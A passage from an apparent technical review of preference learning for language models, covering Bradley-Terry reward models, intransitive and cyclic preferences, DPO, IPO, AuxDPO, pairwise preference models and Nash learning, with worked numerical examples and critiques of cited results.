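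This is true of whole preference tables too. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed win probabilities exactly. Without defaults, the majority must favor the better response in every pair. In Xing's example, where the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C, the order must therefore be A, B, C, but the sizes of the gaps remain unknown. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit if the attention on those pairs is 0.4, 0.2 and 2.0. Rewards of 20, 1 and 0 also fit if the attention on both of A's pairs is about 0.02 and the attention on the third pair stays at 2.0.

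Defaults are therefore worth removing where possible. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the effect of position. A general liking for a familiar format is harder to remove, because it acts like a bonus added to a response's score. The bonus leaves every cycle sum unchanged, so the data can pass every test of Bradley-Terry even when the scores partly measure format.

### Information per label

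Inattentive judgments also contain little information, and the amount falls with the square of attention. For a nearly even pair without a default, the win probability differs from 50% by about β/4 times the reward gap. Halving β halves that difference, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many labels. In general, the information that one label provides about the gap (its *Fisher information*) is

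β² × p(1 − p)

where p is the win probability. It can't exceed β²/4.

Xing derives a minimum number of labels for deciding which of two responses is better. If the gap between them is 1 unit and the permitted error rate is 5%, any method needs at least 4 labels when β is 1, and at least 325 when β is 0.1, the low-attention case. A simple majority vote would need about 1,080 labels in the low-attention case.

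This is a problem for the common practice of collecting extra labels where a reward model is least certain. In an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, even contests are the most informative, but if a contest is even because judges overlook the difference, each extra label adds almost no information. Giving the judges more time or a source to check would help more, because it raises β.

Data other than the choices, such as response times, could help separate pairs that are close from pairs whose gap is hidden. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gaps were known. The most sensitive participant's choices responded six times as sharply to the gap as the least sensitive participant's. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed gap (its size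 and direction) but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, and its average fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the widest gaps.

Annotation platforms often record response times, so this evidence would take little effort to use. But in the bar task, everything relevant was on the screen. A reader who misses a factual error may decide quickly, and the short response time would then wrongly suggest that the incorrect answer is obviously much better.

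### Richer features and the cost of agreement

A reward model can blend qualities for another reason, which is that its network doesn't distinguish them. The two-part split of the loss by Dong and colleagues shows exactly what this costs. For a given pair, let p be the true win probability and f the fitted one. Let q be the average win probability over all pairs that the network's features can't tell apart from this one. Writing KL(p, q) for the divergence when p is true and q approximates it,

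excess loss = average of KL(p, q) + average of KL(q, f)

The excess loss is how far the logistic loss exceeds its lowest possible value for these judgments. The first average is the feature loss. The second is the *agreement cost*, which measures how badly the scores fit even the averaged preferences. The split is exact because f and q are constant within each group of indistinguishable pairs, and the true probabilities in each group average to q.

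In the middle row of Table 11, all the loss is feature loss. Conflicting pairs have a win probability of 80% or 20%, but the features average both to 50%, which loses 0.278 bits. The fitted weights match these averaged probabilities exactly, so the agreement cost is zero. If the prompt determines how easy the facts are to check, a feature recording this would remove the loss.

They don't help when the added distinctions expose a cycle. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess loss (in natural-logarithm units) that covers both possibilities:

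excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ × ℓ² × C

Here e is the mean squared difference between p and q, and ℓ is the log-odds of a win probability of ½ + δ. C measures how often three random responses form a majority cycle under the averaged preferences, with each majority at least δ above one half. Each cycle is weighted in proportion to q(1 − q) for its most lopsided pair.

As features become richer, e can only fall. Dong and colleagues conclude that the agreement cost, C, rises as e falls, but they prove only that a guaranteed minimum for C rises.

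The bound is also loose. For Table 1, with features that distinguish all three responses, it is about 31% of the actual loss. For Table 2 it is zero because there is no majority cycle, although the scores lose 0.069 bits per comparison. The proof covers only rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than q. The best-fitting scores for Table 2 violate this condition, which Dong and colleagues describe as mild, because they predict 74% for A over C where the table has 60%.

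The experiments varied the number of features and measured both parts of the loss. The synthetic data came from several types of annotator who shared a ranking but differed in a cyclic component of their preferences. The real data were ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). Two pretrained sentence encoders supplied the features for the real data. In each dataset, the feature loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of features grew.

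The fall and the rise are both expected from the split. But the total often rose again beyond some intermediate number of features, and since added features can't raise the best achievable total, that increase must come from the fitting. Dong and colleagues fitted one score per group of indistinguishable responses to win probabilities calculated from the full dataset, so a shortage of labels can't be the reason. Their gradient descent may have stopped early or weighted the groups unevenly. In ordinary training, where labels are scarce, extra features can cause overfitting, which is unrelated to cycles.

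They also consider training the features and the reward in repeated rounds, with each round shifting the responses toward those that scored well. The total loss grew over ten simulated rounds. They prove that the process can settle only when every remaining response has the same score. However, their update lacks the usual KL penalty, which would hold the policy near a fixed reference model and let it settle while scores still differed.

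### Several orderings in one language model

A single AI judge can behave like a mixture of judges. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight language models four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit (from the Moral Machine experiment), the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, with four versions of the prompt and both orders of presentation.

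The researchers tested for *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, this condition requires A's probability of beating C to be at least the larger of those two win probabilities. In Table 2, A should beat C at least 90% of the time but does so 60% of the time, a shortfall of 0.3. The researchers compared the average shortfall with the average in 1,000 artificial datasets, generated from a model in which the win probability depends only on the difference in average win rates.

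Real shortfalls were significantly larger than chance would produce in nearly every case, even within a single prompt and order of presentation. The typical excess over chance varied widely. It was 0.092 for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine and 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, whatever the noise. That conclusion is too strong, because the condition follows from a single ordering only if the noise is equally large for every item. Thurstone's Case III, which allows the noise to differ between items, can violate it. If A clearly beats B, and C is a little worse than B but much noisier, A will beat C less often than it beats B. Unequal noise could therefore explain some of the violations without a second ordering.

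Their own explanation is a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. For each choice, the language model in effect draws one ordering at random and follows it, apart from some share of coin flips:

P(A beats B) = sum over orderings k of πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × Pₖ(A beats B)]

where πₖ is the weight of an ordering, αₖ its share of coin flips, and Pₖ its Bradley-Terry prediction. Table 12 gives the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally.

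**Table 12: effective number of orderings**

| Language model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
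| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

*The fitting procedure did not converge well.

The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs as well as a single Bradley-Terry model or better. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives. They were small or absent for jokes and city populations, even though several models had counts above 2 on those tasks. The exact counts are therefore somewhat doubtful, especially those near the limit of five. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

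Some of the orderings look like competing values. In the Moral Machine, the largest component of human choices (59%) favors saving children and pregnant women, and the next (26%) favors saving doctors and executives. That mixture comes from many people, while Gemma 4 31B followed a single ordering similar to the largest human one. On factual tasks, the orderings look more like mistakes. DeepSeek-R1's main ordering ranked Denver, the 19th-largest US city, 41st, while two others, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked it third.

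A developer who used such a model as the only judge would thus still be pooling several orderings. The fit uses only how often each item beat each other item, so it doesn't show whether the model keeps to one ordering within a conversation. Asking for several comparisons in the same conversation would test that, and would also show whether the choices behave like a mixture at all.

### Several scores and the weighted sum

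One remedy is to score each quality of a response separately. Psychometricians have done the equivalent for decades. Leucht and Miller (1992) grouped test questions by the blend of abilities they measured and fitted a separate scale to each group in *Unidimensional calibrations and interpretations of composite traits for multidimensional tests*. In simulated data, this made the scores easier to interpret and the estimates more robust, with almost no loss of fit.

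The cleanest data for a reward model come from asking judges separate questions, such as which response is more accurate and which has the better tone. Each score then needs to fit only one kind of judgment, and the developer can see what it measures. Judges are also more likely to check accuracy when asked about it directly.

Training a policy still requires deciding how to combine the scores. A sum with fixed weights is again a single score, so its cycle sums are zero and it can't reproduce Table 1 or Table 2. The advantage is that someone has chosen the weights deliberately, whereas in Table 11 the mix of pairs determined them. Weights that depend on the prompt would also solve the problem of facts that are hard to check, if those facts can be identified from the prompt, but each response to a given prompt would still have one number.

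A single score can also represent some rules that don't add the qualities together. For example, rejecting every response below some level of accuracy and ranking the rest by tone gives a consistent order. The threshold rule that Tversky studied can produce cycles because it applies to the difference between two responses instead of the level of each.

Adding scores for several qualities into one can lose information that the separate scores contain. For example, the judge who squared differences in accuracy but not in tone had circular preferences among three answers. The accuracy scores and the tone scores are each perfectly consistent, and together they are enough to predict the judge's choices. But every weighted sum of them either puts the middle answer between the other two or makes all three equal, so no weighted sum can reproduce the circular preferences.

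The same is true of mixtures of judges. In the earlier population, half the judges follow Bradley-Terry scores and the other half are indifferent. Averaging the two groups' win probabilities gives the correct 72% for A over C, but averaging their scores and then converting the result to a probability gives 80%.

Several scores are enough if the weights are known when the policy is trained or used and don't depend on which two responses are being compared. For example, a product team may know that accuracy matters most for legal questions, or a user may say how much tone matters. If the weights change from pair to pair, the scores have to stay separate until both responses are known, and the model has to predict a preference between the two responses instead of a value for each.

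## Training on comparisons without a separate reward model

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that passing comparisons through a reward model can only lose information. DPO, the best-known way of skipping the reward model, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, but it doesn't avoid the compression because the policy itself still gives each response one score.

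### The implicit reward in DPO

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, derive DPO from the two-stage method. In symbols, the optimal policy for a reward r is

π(A) = π_ref(A) × e^(r(A)/β) / Z

Here π(A) and π_ref(A) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model write response A, and Z makes the policy's probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

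r(A) = β ln [π(A) / π_ref(A)] + β ln Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can calculate it for a real language model. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so it cancels. What remains is the *implicit reward*,

s(A) = β ln [π(A) / π_ref(A)]

DPO puts this score into the ordinary logistic loss and adjusts the policy to minimize that loss. If β is 1 and A is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, A's implicit reward is ln 2, or 0.69. Training needs no reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, states that it involves no "loss of generality".

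If the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses, its implicit rewards can take any values, apart from a shared constant, so the DPO loss is lowest at the Bradley-Terry fit. The resulting policy is the one that two-stage training would ideally produce from the same comparisons, and it has lost the same information.

For Table 1, the fitted scores are equal, so DPO returns the reference model for any β. For Table 2, DPO raises B the most relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, but the dataset still contains every pair equally often. With β = 1, the trained policy produces A 66% of the time, B 26% and C 8%. A is still the most common response, but B's probability has grown more, by a factor of 1.28 compared with 1.11 for A.

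### IPO and the average win rate

DPO has a further problem with one-sided data. If A wins every comparison with B, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, so the optimal policy gives B zero probability, however large β is. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), this was one reason Azar and colleagues proposed *identity preference optimization* (IPO) in 2023. The other was that a policy that maximizes a fitted reward may not do well when judged by the actual win probabilities.

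IPO therefore starts from the win probabilities. It maximizes

average probability of beating the opponent's response − τ × (divergence from the reference model)

The opponent is a fixed policy, and τ sets the strength of the penalty, as β does in DPO. Bradley-Terry appears nowhere in this objective, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls the method "preference model free". But the ideal policy is

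π(A) proportional to π_ref(A) × e^(w(A)/τ)

where w(A) is A's average probability of beating the opponent's responses. This is again one number per response. Bradley-Terry fitting on balanced data ranks responses by average win rate, while IPO uses the average win rate as the score itself.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the reference model as the opponent. If that model generates A, B and C equally often, and a response has an even chance against itself, every w in Table 1 is 0.5, so IPO returns the reference model, as DPO does. Under the same assumptions, w in Table 2 is 0.567 for A, 0.600 for B and 0.333 for C.

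**Table 13: ideal policies when the reference model writes A, B and C equally often**

| Preferences | Method | Penalty strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | DPO or IPO | any | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Table 2 | DPO | 1 | 40% | 46% | 14% |
| Table 2 | DPO | 0.1 | 19% | 81% | 0% |
| Table 2 | IPO | 1 | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| Table 2 | IPO | 0.1 | 40% | 56% | 4% |

IPO keeps the model closer to the reference model than DPO does at the same penalty strength, because two average win rates can't differ by more than 1. It also handles one-sided data better. If A always beats B and the reference model writes each half the time, IPO with τ = 1 trains the model to write A 62% of the time, while DPO trains it to write A every time.

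The ranking in Table 13 depends on the mix of comparisons. If developers draw the pairs from a reference model that writes A more than half the time, and B and C equally often, both methods score A above B. The reference model then influences the policy in two ways, through the penalty and through the choice of comparisons.

In practice, IPO trains on recorded comparisons with a squared loss:

[ln (π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − ln (π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) − 1/(2τ)]²

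In IPO, each judgment for A pulls the gap between A and B toward 1/(2τ), and each judgment for B pulls it toward −1/(2τ). If A wins with probability p and there are no other responses, the gap settles at (p − ½)/τ. With three or more responses, the gaps have to be differences of scores, so IPO fits the scores by least squares. This resembles the method of Jiang, Lim and colleagues, but with win probabilities instead of log-odds. Both methods discard a cyclic remainder.

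IPO's scores lose information even when Bradley-Terry fits perfectly. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 94% of the time. Converting the average win rates back into pairwise probabilities, by adding ½ to the gap between each pair, gives 75%, 75% and 99%. IPO's stated goal needs only the average win rates because the opponent is fixed, but the loss matters if the opponent can change. In Table 2, for example, B has the best average, but a policy that always writes B loses 60% of its comparisons with one that always writes A.

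### When the network cannot express the scores

So far the policy could give each response any probability, but a real language model can't, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all its responses and raising one changes others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can fail under this constraint even when the judgments follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

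A reward function can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for the reward of each response to each prompt. The implicit rewards that a network can express form a surface in this space, with at most as many dimensions as the network has parameters. If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it. Otherwise, DPO finds the closest point on the surface in KL divergence, and that point depends on the mix of comparisons, as it does for a misspecified reward model.

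Their example has three responses, with true rewards of 2 for the best, 1 for the middle one and 0 for the worst. The policy has a single parameter θ and writes the middle, best and worst responses in the proportions

e^θ : e^−θ : 1

At the start, θ is 0 and all three responses are equally likely. Making the best response more likely always makes the middle one less likely. The implicit rewards are βθ for the middle response, −βθ for the best and 0 for the worst, apart from a shared constant.

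Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and worst responses. The middle one wins 73% of them, which requires a score gap of 1, so DPO sets βθ to 1. The best response then gets an implicit reward of −1, the lowest of the three. With β = 10, the policy produces the middle response 36.7% of the time, the worst 33.2% and the best 30.1%. Its average true reward falls from 1 to 0.97. Two-stage training with an accurate reward model would instead move θ to about −0.05, making the best response the most common, at 35.0%, and raising the average true reward to 1.02.

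With equal numbers of each comparison, DPO also moves in the right direction. It moves in the wrong direction once the middle–worst pair appears more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. The calculation assumes unlimited data and an exact minimum, so neither more data nor a better optimizer would prevent this. Poor coverage isn't the cause either, since the reference model generates all three responses equally often.

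Gopalan and colleagues distinguish this *preference reversal*, in which the better response becomes less likely and the worse one more likely, from a milder effect that earlier studies found in DPO. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards, so training can lower the probability of the chosen response as long as the rejected one's falls further.

### Separating the two losses

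The example and Table 2 are both cases of misspecification, but with different causes. In Table 2, no set of scores fits the preferences. In the example, a set of scores fits the preferences perfectly, but the policy can't represent those scores. A larger network can fix only the problem in the example.

The two losses add up exactly if we measure both in KL divergence over the same pairs:

total loss = KL(actual, best free scores) + KL(best free scores, policy's scores)

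The first term is the loss from the *scalar form*, which scores each response with one number. The second is the loss from the limited policy. There is no cross term because the best free scores reproduce every response's total wins, so their errors cancel when we compare them with any other set of scores.

Suppose we train the one-parameter policy, which gives A, B and C probabilities in the proportions e^θ : e^−θ : 1, on Table 2 with equal numbers of each comparison. The best fit has βθ = −0.067 and loses 0.195 bits per comparison. Of this, 0.069 comes from the scalar form, as before, and 0.126 comes from the limited policy. For Table 1, the same policy loses 0.082 bits, all from the scalar form, because a policy with θ = 0 gives the best-fitting scores.

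Real datasets rarely contain enough repeated judgments to calculate both terms. A developer can isolate the second term by generating labels from the scores of a known reward model. Because a scalar reward produced those labels, any loss that remains with plentiful data comes from the limited policy or from imperfect optimization.

Dong and colleagues extend their split into feature loss and agreement cost to DPO. DPO's implicit reward for a text is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments a language model writes one at a time. They prove that this sum adds no further loss if the network's features identify which opening tokens two responses share, because any score for a whole response can then be written as a series of changes from one token to the next. Their experiments with DPO showed the same pattern as those with reward models.

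However, their lower bound for DPO uses the wrong factor. The feature loss is at least 2 times the mean squared difference between the true and averaged win probabilities, as in their bound for reward models, not 8 times. If the true probability is 80% and the averaged probability is 50%, the loss is 0.19 nats, which is less than the 0.72 that a factor of 8 gives.

Their two terms also don't separate misfit caused by the scalar form from misfit caused by the limited policy. The one-parameter policy distinguishes all three responses, so its feature loss is zero and all of its misfit would count as agreement cost, even when one set of scores fits the preferences perfectly.

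### The AuxDPO repair

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a correction δ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. Without restrictions, the corrections could explain every label and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only corrections that would leave the result of two-stage training unchanged, to a close approximation when the penalty is strong. For a single prompt, the condition is

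sum over responses of π_ref(A) × δ(A) × (gradient of ln π(A)) = 0

where the gradient is taken at the reference model.

In the three-response example, the condition requires the best and middle responses to get the same correction. The true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 then split in only one way, into implicit rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 and corrections of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. βθ is therefore −0.5, which is the two-stage answer, and it no longer depends on how often each pair appears. After training, developers discard the corrections and keep the policy.

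The guarantee is harder to extend to a large model. The condition has one equation for each trainable parameter, and a fully trainable model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses. Enforcing that many equations exactly on the training data would usually force every correction to zero, which would reduce the method to ordinary DPO. For large models, AuxDPO instead penalizes violations of the condition within each batch. Some of its benefit may therefore come from letting the corrections account for labels that are hard to fit.

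The experiments show clear gains. In one, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects.

**Table 14: accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro**

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP, a variant of DPO | 32.6% | 48.3% |
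| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

They also measured each model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, meaning how often it gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. After training on UltraFeedback, DPO improved the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 14% relative to its starting point, and AuxDPO improved it by 32%. For the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, DPO reduced accuracy by 8% and AuxDPO raised it by 18%. IPO did slightly better than AuxDPO in one test of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

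The advantage was also large when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as the theory predicts for policies with little freedom. But the comparisons include no two-stage baseline, so they don't test whether AuxDPO matches two-stage training on real language models.

### When DPO or two-stage training does better

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out which method performs better under different limits on the two networks. They assume that a true reward exists and that judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. For the case of unlimited data and exact optimization, they compare the policies by average true reward minus the KL penalty.

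**Table 15: DPO and two-stage training with unlimited data**

| What the networks can represent | Better method |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | Equal |
| The true reward, but not the best policy | Two-stage training, or equal |
| The best policy, but not the true reward | DPO, or equal |
| Neither, with the same limits on explicit and implicit rewards | Equal |
| Neither, with different limits | Either |

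The three-response example belongs in the second row. An accurate reward model scores all three responses correctly, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy that the single parameter allows. In the third row, a small reward model makes errors that carry over to the policy, while DPO can fit the comparisons directly.

In the fourth row, *online DPO* can beat both methods. It collects new comparisons between the current policy's responses during training, so the fit improves on the responses the policy is now most likely to produce. In the second row, online DPO doesn't always help. Shi and colleagues give an example in which even a sampling scheme designed to speed up online DPO leaves the gap unchanged.

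They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. To limit the policy, they froze half of its layers. To limit the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. Two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, but in that test it used the true reward itself, so it avoided the errors of learning a reward from comparisons. It lost when only the reward model was limited and when both were limited. They attribute the loss in the second case to the weakness of their reward model.

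With limited data, DPO is harder than training a reward model because a policy generates one token at a time, and the right probability for the first token depends on everything that could follow it. Suppose β is 1 and a first token can lead to two endings, with rewards of 2 and 0. If the reference model writes each ending half the time, the token's value is ln(½e² + ½) ≈ 1.43. If it writes the better ending only 10% of the time, the value is 0.49. A reward model only has to learn the two rewards, but the policy also has to learn these token values, which depend on the reference model.

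Shi and colleagues prove that skipping the separate reward model can increase error when the reward depends on only k of d features. In a two-token task with n comparisons, the squared error of the reward model's score gaps shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. Achieving the first rate requires searching all sets of k features, which is impractical when d is large. A practical alternative has a guaranteed rate of only √(k log d / n), which is no better than d/n once n exceeds about d². Their lower limit for DPO also applies only above about that point, so the proof shows an advantage only for the impractical method. Their experiments are better evidence for ordinary training. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, and the difference was larger with less data.

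### A claimed advantage on misspecified preferences

All these results assume that some true reward explains the preferences. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, claims that two-stage training also does better when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. If γ is the largest difference between the actual win probabilities and the closest Bradley-Terry predictions, then under Guo's theorem DPO loses at least a constant times γ in reward, while two-stage training loses at most a constant times γ². When γ is 0.1, γ² is ten times smaller, so the difference could be large.

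The theorem assumes that the reward model can represent a reward within about γ² of the true one, but this doesn't mean that training will find it. In Guo's argument for DPO, a share γ of judgments are effectively coin flips. If A should win 80% of the time and γ is 0.1, it wins 77%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.21. A reward model that minimizes the same loss on the same judgments also fits a gap of 1.21, however flexible it is. Its error is therefore proportional to γ too, and the claimed advantage doesn't follow.

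Guo's simulations don't show a second-order loss either. For a reward model of width 1,024, the average reward from two-stage training fell from 0.940 with no misspecification to 0.872 at γ = 0.1 and 0.821 at γ = 0.2. Doubling γ multiplied the loss by about 1.75, whereas a second-order loss would have quadrupled. DPO's losses were larger, with rewards of 0.821 and 0.731, but grew by almost the same factor. The theorem doesn't explain why two-stage training did better in these simulations.

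### Why two-stage training often wins in practice

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same policy if the explicit and implicit rewards can take the same forms and optimization is exact. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy can express the best solution. They then tried to reproduce this result by training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same starting model and comparisons for both methods.

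They used DPO as the optimizer for both versions. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones formed a new training pair. Swamy and colleagues also call this online DPO, but unlike the method Shi and colleagues studied, it gets its new labels from a reward model instead of a judge. The new pairs therefore contained no new information about human preferences, but the two-stage version still won clearly in GPT-4o's judgments. It even improved a policy that had already been trained with DPO on the original comparisons.

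Several explanations for the gap failed. Training DPO for twice as long didn't close it, and nearly tripling the number of pairs labeled by the reward model barely helped. The two-stage version still improved the DPO policy when all the original comparisons were between summaries from the starting model, so the gain didn't depend on varied data.

The two kinds of reward still differed in how easily they could be learned. A network that scored whole summaries predicted held-out comparisons better than one whose score was a sum of token log-probabilities, and adding DPO's reference model made the second network's predictions worse. The more accurate networks were also better at picking the best of many new summaries. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn the reward from fewer comparisons. On their account, reinforcement learning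 then has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Another result supports this explanation: a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

If this explanation is right, two-stage training has the advantage when comparisons are scarce and good responses are easier to recognize than to write. The advantage should shrink when recognizing a good response is as hard as writing one, or when the reward model is too small for the task.

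## Training against a model of pairwise preferences

DPO and IPO skip the reward model but still give each response one score, so neither can represent the cycle in Table 1. Representing it requires a model that takes two responses together and predicts which one wins. Such a model estimates how likely a response is to beat a particular rival, not how good the response is by itself, so developers must also choose which rivals to compare the policy's responses against.

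### Reading both responses

A *pairwise preference model* is usually a language model that reads the prompt and both responses, then outputs the probability that the first response wins. Training minimizes the same logistic loss used for a reward model, but the log-odds don't have to be a difference of scores. With enough data, a flexible enough network can therefore reproduce both Table 1 and Table 2 exactly.

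*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) points out that the mix of comparisons also matters less for a preference model. Comparing A with B more often changes the best-fitting scores for Table 2, but it doesn't change how often A beats B. Developers who collect new comparisons as the policy improves can keep training the same preference model on them. In practice, a network will still be more accurate on the kinds of pairs it has seen often.

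Comparing every pair of responses with a preference model takes more compute than scoring each response with a reward model. Eight responses require 28 passes instead of eight, and 64 responses require 2,016 instead of 64.

The order of the responses also affects the prediction. A language model reads from left to right, so it processes only the second response with the other in view. Developers usually shuffle the order in the training data, but the predictions still depend heavily on it, according to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A model might give A a 70% chance of being preferred when A comes first, but only 40% when B comes first. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders gives A 55.5%, but requires twice as many passes through the model.

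### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems with their *General Preference Model*. The network reads each response separately, as a reward model does, but outputs a list of numbers (an *embedding*) instead of one score. A fixed formula then compares two embeddings. With two numbers per response, A = (a₁, a₂) and B = (b₁, b₂), the formula is

log-odds of A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

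Swapping A and B only reverses the sign of the difference between their scores, so the order of the responses can't affect the prediction. Scoring eight responses takes eight passes through the network, and the 28 pairwise comparisons are then simple arithmetic.

The formula can produce cycles because it depends on direction. If we draw each embedding as an arrow from the origin, A is favored over B when B's arrow lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from A's. Three arrows spaced evenly around a circle are each favored over the next counterclockwise. If each arrow is 0.89 long, the log-odds are 0.693, as in Table 1.

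The embeddings (1, 0) for A, (2.71, 0.405) for B and (−2.71, 0.405) for C reproduce Table 2. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the second number is 1 for every response, since the formula then reduces to a₁ − b₁.

For longer embeddings, the model applies the formula to each successive pair of numbers and adds the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can reproduce any preference table if the embeddings are long enough. A table of ten responses may need ten numbers per response, so a model with a fixed embedding length can't represent every possible table for a large set of responses. Their experiments used embeddings of two to eight numbers.

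The trained version also has a separate part of the network that computes a weight for each pair of numbers from the prompt, and it rescales every embedding to a length of 1. After this rescaling, embeddings with only two numbers can't reproduce Table 2, because the log-odds depend only on the angle between the arrows. Four numbers are enough, because the second pair can bring each embedding's length to 1 while getting zero weight.

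### Results on cyclic data and benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on cycles using UltraFeedback, which has separate ratings of each response for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They selected sets of responses that form a cycle if the quality used to compare them changes from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples.

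The General Preference Model was right on 100% of the test pairs in all four datasets, while Bradley-Terry models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. Any set of scores must get at least one pair in a cycle wrong, which limits it to 66.7% on cycles of three. So the General Preference Model can learn cycles. The experiment doesn't measure how common they are, because the researchers selected only cyclic data. These cycles could also arise without anyone having a circular preference, since the ratings for each quality are consistent by themselves.

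The model also outperformed Bradley-Terry on RewardBench after training on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy was 82.3% at the best embedding length, compared with 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the corresponding accuracies were 91.9% and 90.6%.

The ability to represent cycles can't directly explain these gains, because RewardBench tests isolated pairs, which some set of scores can always order correctly. The extra numbers or the adjustment for the prompt may make the network easier to train. The smaller gain also depends on design choices, since 3 of the 16 versions built on the Llama model scored below Bradley-Terry.

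Zhang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B policies with both kinds of model. In each round, the policy wrote several responses to a prompt, and one of two training algorithms compared each response with the others. SPPO averaged the response's win probabilities, while *General Preference Optimization* averaged its log-odds of winning. The algorithm then raised or lowered the response's probability according to that average. Under Bradley-Terry, a response's average log-odds are its score minus the group's mean score, so *General Preference Optimization* works with either model.

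The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a policy's answers against reference answers. Policies trained with the General Preference Model had higher win rates than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all 12 comparisons. But they also gave longer answers, and when the benchmark corrected for length, their win rates were lower in 10 of the 12. In the last round of General Preference Optimization with the 8-billion-parameter models, the policy trained with the General Preference Model gave answers 65% longer than the Bradley-Terry policy's. Its win rate was higher before the correction (41.5% against 38.6%) and lower after it (39.0% against 40.4%).

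Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model may favor answers for being comprehensive, but it may equally have learned a bias toward length. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades each answer, the 8-billion-parameter version did worse than Bradley-Terry in all six comparisons.

### The game and the Nash policy

IPO fixes the opponent in advance, and doing so can favor B over A in Table 2. Munos and colleagues instead treat training as a game in which two players each choose a policy. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that its policy's response is preferred to the other's.

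The *Nash policy* is the one with the highest win rate against whichever opponent beats it most often. It is named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The Nash policy guarantees a win rate of at least 50% against every opponent, and no policy can guarantee more, because every policy wins exactly half its comparisons with a copy of itself.

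Suppose a policy writes A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. In Table 1, its win rate against an opponent that always writes A is

a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3

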